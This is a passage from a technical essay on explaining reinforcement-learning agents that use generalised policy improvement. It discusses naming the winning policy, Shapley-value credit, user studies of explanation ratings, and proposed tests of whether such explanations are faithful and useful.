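| First | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Second | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Third | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Total | (8, 4) | (7, 8) |

The totals differ for both colours, but the agent acts as the forecast assumed until its last choice. π₂ becomes the winner at the second step, yet the agent still takes the action that π₁ would take. Someone told only which policies won might think the agent had changed course at that step.

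The extra detail would require a lot of computation for a large library. With 32 policies, 10 features and 50 steps, the agent would have to make 16,000 predictions for each action.

### Dividing the credit

Beechey and colleagues explain an agent through the parts of what it observes, such as the squares of a game board. They calculate what would happen if the agent could not see some of the parts, and how much revealing each one changes the result. Averaging this change over every order of revealing the parts gives each part's Shapley value, a measure of credit from game theory.

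How much credit a fact gets depends on whether the explanation is about the agent's result or a prediction of that result. In noughts and crosses, when the opponent threatens to complete a line, its two marks get the most credit for the agent's result, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line. The marks get no credit for a prediction of the result, because two perfect players always draw, so the prediction is a draw whatever the board looks like.

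Shapley values could also divide the credit for a GPI agent's action among its base policies. Suppose the agent chooses at random when it has no policies or when actions tie. At the start of the token example, it takes M with probability 1/3 if it has no policies, 1/2 if it has only π₂, and 1 if it has π₁ or both. π₁ gets a credit of about 0.58 and π₂ about 0.08. In the second state, either policy alone makes the agent take p, so each gets 0.25, although only π₂ wins.

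This gives some credit to a backup policy, which naming only the winner leaves out. But the numbers depend on how we assume an agent without policies would act. Beechey and colleagues face a similar problem, since they have to assume how an agent would act if it couldn't see part of its situation.

### Ratings and understanding

An exact explanation may still mean little to the person who receives it. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed people a robot before and after it moved, with an explanation that cited either an action value or a probability of success. For example, the explanation might be that the robot moved right because that action had a value of 0.621, or because it gave an 89.7% chance of reaching a table. The researchers recruited 228 people online, excluded those who finished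 too quickly, and analysed the ratings of the remaining 183.

The 84 people with little knowledge of machine learning rated the usefulness of action values at 1.94 out of 10 on average, and that of probabilities at 7.56. The 22 people who considered themselves experts rated action values at 7.33 and probabilities at 8.36. The forecast in "The fridge policy won, with a forecast of 0.90" is an action value, so most non-experts would probably find it unhelpful. Comparing the values of two actions, as the action margin does, raised the non-experts' average rating only from 1.38 to 2.50.

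The higher ratings for probabilities don't show that the probabilities contained more information. One of the researchers' methods calculates the probability from the action value Q. If the final reward is 1, the formula is ½ log₁₀ Q + 1, limited to the range 0 to 1. A Q of 0.621 therefore becomes 89.7%, the figure in the example. The percentage is easier to understand, but a listener could easily mistake it for a measured success rate.

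An explanation can also help people more than their ratings suggest. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of summarizing how a team of agents coordinates its tasks, one of them new. The new summaries helped people answer questions about coordination, but people showed only a limited preference for them in their ratings, possibly because the other format resembled a familiar flowchart. A test of GPI explanations should therefore include questions with right and wrong answers.

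### Four tests for GPI explanations

Research on saliency maps shows why such tests are necessary, since a highlighted object may look like the reason for an action even if changing the object would not change the action. Saulières describes how Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested the reliability of these maps by altering the images that agents received. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the title of their paper, suggests using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them separately. The corresponding intervention for GPI is to remove the winning policy.

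A tester could take several hundred states from the agent's episodes on new tasks, remove the winning policy in each state and let the agent choose again. The proportion of states in which the agent's action changes would show how often its choice depended on the winning policy. The tester should also remove near-duplicate policies as a group, since each can replace the others. Removing a policy for a whole episode would show how much reward the agent loses without it.

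A winning policy can pass this test even if its forecast is wrong. In the earlier example with forecast errors, π₁ won with L only because the agent overestimated that combination. Removing π₁ would change the action, so π₁ would pass even though the overestimate led the agent to choose badly. An explanation can also be faithful and fail the test, because the policy that would win if the winner were removed may favour the same action.

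Checking the forecasts requires rollouts, which are simulated runs from a chosen state. The tester takes the agent's action, follows the winning policy and compares the resulting features with the predicted ones. Further runs should cover the runner-up policy and the best alternative action, because both margins depend on their forecasts too. The winning policy's forecast is likely to be too high because of selection bias.

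The number of runs needed depends on how much the returns vary. If the returns have a standard deviation of 3, 100 runs for each of two options give a standard error of about 0.42 for the difference in mean return. That is enough to detect a true difference of 1 fairly often, but not one of 0.3.

In another set of runs, the agent should use GPI after its first action, so the tester can measure how wrong a listener would be to treat the forecast as a prediction of what the agent will do. Rollouts can show whether an explanation is accurate about consequences in the states the tester chose, but not that the forecast determined the action. They also require a simulator or an environment that the tester can safely reset.

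To test whether the winner depends on chance in training, a developer could retrain the network that predicts successor features, perhaps ten times with different random starting points, and compare the winners in the same states. The base policies should stay fixed, because otherwise "the red-seeking policy" might behave differently each time. The developer should also record the actions, since the action might stay the same even when the winner changes.

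High agreement between networks can arise by chance. If one policy wins in 90% of states in each network and another wins in the remaining 10%, the two networks would agree in 82% of states even if their winners were otherwise unrelated. Networks can also agree because they share an error, which can happen if they learned from the same limited experience, such as the single opponent that Lin, Lam and Fern's agent trained against. Low agreement would be a reason to distrust general claims about which policy suits a situation, but each explanation could still be faithful to the network that produced it.

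The remaining test is whether the explanations help people predict the agent's next action. One group would see only the agent's actions, another would also see the name of the winning policy, and a third would see the name and the predicted features. A fourth group should see the name of a randomly chosen policy, in case any explanation makes people pay more attention. As in Anderson and colleagues' study, people should predict each action before they see its explanation, so they must apply what they learned from earlier explanations.

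The tester could also ask what an explanation implies about the agent's next move. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this question, along with whether the explanation is reasonable and helpful. Comparing the answers with the agent's real moves would show whether people wrongly expect the agent to act as the winning policy would. The tester should include enough states where GPI takes an action that no base policy would take, and report the results for these states separately, because a benefit in other states could otherwise hide harm in these.

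Such a study would need more people than the roughly 31 per group that Anderson and colleagues had. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% by the usual statistical standards would take about 170 people per group if each person made one prediction. Several predictions per person would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be related.

If people predicted the agent's actions better with the explanations, that would show that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful, since an invented reason can also match an agent's habits. A faithful explanation might not help if people already found the agent easy to predict, as they did at four of Anderson and colleagues' decision points.

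### Large libraries and policies without names

These explanations assume that the winning policy's name means something to the reader. If a library contains hundreds of policies with labels such as "policy 17", a critic could reasonably object that "policy 17 won" explains nothing to a person.

The explanation can leave out the label and describe what the agent expected. An explanation such as "The agent took M because it predicted eight red tokens and four blue ones if it then followed one of its old policies" works for any library size. When there are many features, a minimal sufficient explanation can shorten the description. These explanations were consistently very short in Lin, Lam and Fern's moon-landing examples. The listener needs to hear only about the winner and the option they expected the agent to choose, not the whole library.

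This answer fails if the features are also unreadable. Lin, Lam and Fern argue that meaningful features are often worth the effort of designing them, and that designers can find many in the environment's existing variables and rewards. In their scheme, some features describe what happens during an episode and others describe how it ends. For GPI, a weighted sum of the features must also be able to represent the rewards, so the most readable set may not be good enough for choosing actions.

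Another option is to describe each policy by what it usually does. This could give people useful background, and *xSRL* (2024) provides some evidence that it helps. In its studies, 270 people answered questions about agents in a navigation task after seeing explanations of single actions, of the agent's overall behaviour, or of both.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
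|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Overall behaviour | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Naming the winning policy explains a single action, so people might understand the explanation better if they first saw what the main policies do. Even with an overview, explanations of single actions may not always help. In the table, adding them to an overview did not improve answers about unsafe agents. A description of a policy's usual behaviour can also mislead, as when the blue-seeking policy won because it would collect only two blue tokens.

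The label "policy 17" is more useful to a developer, who can look up how the agent learned that policy, run it from the current state, and retrain or remove it if its forecasts are wrong.
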